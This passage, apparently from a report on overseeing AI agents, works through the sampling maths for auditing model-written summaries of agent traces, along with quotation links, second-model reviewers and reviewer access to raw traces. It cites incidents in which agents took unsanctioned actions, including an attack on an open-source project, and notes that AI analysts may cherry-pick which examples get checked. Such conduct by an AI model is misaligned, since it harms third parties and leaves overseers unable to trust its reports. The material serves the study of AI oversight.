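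In an audit of 611 actions, the recipient, amount or file appeared together with its action in 71% of entries in prose ledgers, but in only 30% of entries in ledgers with fixed sections from the same model. One fixed-section ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount that a spending rule required. If a second model summarised the prose ledgers and kept 71% of the remaining details, only about half of the original details would survive (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). This calculation is illustrative, but it shows why each extra layer of summary needs a good reason.

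Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the traces after writing ledgers and to have a person read the trace before any decision with serious consequences. They did not test agents that try to mislead the model that writes the ledger.

### How many summaries to check

A person can estimate how often a model's summaries are wrong by comparing a random sample of them with the traces. If a share p of the summaries is faulty, the chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 − p. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one faulty summary is

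`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

For a 95% chance that a random sample includes at least one faulty summary, the number of checks has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of summaries that are faulty. That is 149 checks if 2% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are. These figures assume a very large collection, and a small one needs somewhat fewer checks.

Checking a summary for omissions means reading the whole trace, since a missing fact could be anywhere in it. A median SHADE-Arena trace would take a person nearly an hour and a half to read. At that rate, 149 checks take about five working weeks, and 2,995 take more than two years.

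The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every faulty summary. In the Magentic-UI experiments, people caught only 54% of the agent's wrong answers. A checker with that success rate would need 276 checks instead of 149, because they would correctly flag only about 1.1% of the summaries as faulty.

If all 149 summaries are sound, the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the collection are faulty. That is enough for many purposes. But 2% of a million summaries is 20,000, and the reviewer can't tell from the sample how serious the worst errors among them are.

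In AISI's incident, a small random sample of runs could have shown that agents were overstepping their task fairly often, but it would probably have missed the attack on the open-source project. Ten of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, so someone who read ten runs at random would have had about a 59% chance of finding at least one of those. The chance of picking the run with the attack was only ten in 122, or 8%.

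The odds are much worse in a larger collection. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in July 2026, and six of them belonged to the incidents it disclosed that month. A random sample of 2,995 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six. People would have had to read around 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Anthropic was right to search the whole collection automatically, and random checks are better suited to measuring how much such a search misses.

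The best plan is probably to check runs at random and to read in full every run that set off an independent alarm, such as one for unexpected network traffic or a change in a live database. Reviewers should keep the two groups separate when calculating a fault rate, because runs with alarms are likely to have more problems than the rest.

The model that wrote the summaries must not choose which ones people check, because the formula works only if every summary has the same chance of selection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are faulty because the model misunderstood the traces. If it then picks 149 "representative" examples, it may well choose the runs it found clear, even without being dishonest, and all 149 could be sound. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), from Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, warns that AI analysts may cherry-pick examples and that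 such mistakes don't show in the final output.

A simple random number generator outside the model's control is enough to pick the sample. Reviewers should draw the sample only after the model has finished every summary, so that the model can't take more care over the ones people will read.

### Quotations linked to the trace

A reviewer can check a summary much faster if each claim comes with an exact quotation and a link to its place in the trace. Inspect Scout already numbers the messages in a trace so that a model can link to specific ones, as Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains. Ordinary software can then use very little compute to confirm that the quoted words appear where the link points, which rules out invented quotations.

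An exact quotation can still mislead. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in one passage that it was dealing with the real GitHub and in another that GitHub "IS. NOT. REAL." Such contradictions often appeared within the same trace, so a summariser could support either account of the model's beliefs with a genuine quotation and a working link. Järviniemi and colleagues address this by counting how often each kind of statement occurs, and they state that they chose their printed excerpts for clarity.

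Links also can't lead a reader to something the summary leaves out. Pilditch and colleagues advise reviewers to inspect both the supporting passages and the steps the model took to produce its analysis. Those steps at least show what the model searched for.

Evidence that links help people catch errors is weak. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate their links on one long run but don't measure whether reviewers judge better with them. In the Magentic-UI research, a linked display didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Links are still worth having because they make disputes easier to settle, even if they don't make readers more suspicious.

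### A second reader from another model family

A second model can read the same trace and report where it disagrees with the first, as a check interpreter does in court. The second model adds nothing if it misses the same problems as the first. But if each misses one problem in five and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25.

Reviewing a trace with a model from a different company than the agent's should make the reviewer's and the agent's mistakes less alike, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Transect lets several models judge a trace separately. In the published example, however, the main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the same model labelled each of the agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels for the type of research activity agreed for 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues note that this measures consistency, and that only comparison with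 something like expert labels could establish accuracy.

A test in *Write Once, Check Many* came closer to this arrangement, with a Qwen model reading ledgers that a Gemma model had written. Qwen did better with the ledgers than with the full traces on two of three groups of rules, but it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. The researchers were testing whether ledgers work with a different reader, and didn't measure how many of Gemma's mistakes Qwen would have caught.

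AISI's follow-up shows that models from different companies can share a mistake. When asked whether the maintainer was real, all seven models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking that he or she was simulated. One was that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding tool, although human developers commonly have such files. The models were answering from the agent's position in the task, so an outside reader might have done better.

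The second model must at least read the trace itself. If it reads only the first model's summary, it can notice a contradiction but can't discover what the summary omitted. Withholding the first model's verdict would also help, because the verdict might influence the second model. When the two models disagree, a person should read the passages in question. The random checks should also include some traces on which the models agree.

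### A right to open the trace

A link helps reviewers only if they are allowed to open it. The evidence for giving reviewers access is better than the evidence for the other two aids, though most of it is indirect. Rereading the trace worked much better than the ledger when an agent operated a computer, and AISI needed the traces to find the 19 actions. The closest experiment with people is probably by Yi and colleagues, in which students accepted fewer harmful changes to an agent's instructions when they could also see three raw traces.

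Every reader can have access to the whole trace without being shown all of it. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave their small model both the ledger and the full log of actions, its score on rules that combined facts fell from 0.777 to 0.691.

The right to inspect traces should include the model's reasoning where it exists. Järviniemi and colleagues found this reasoning "crucial" for understanding the incident, though they acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify it or the answers to their questions, since both came from the models under investigation.

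AISI and Anthropic agreed on terms for this investigation that other organisations could copy. A few researchers on each side could study the unredacted traces, while a larger group worked with versions that left out sensitive information. AISI is also giving METR the traces for an independent review. AISI could offer this access because it had run the tests itself and held the records. A customer or regulator who depends on another company's agent would need a contract or a law to get the same access.
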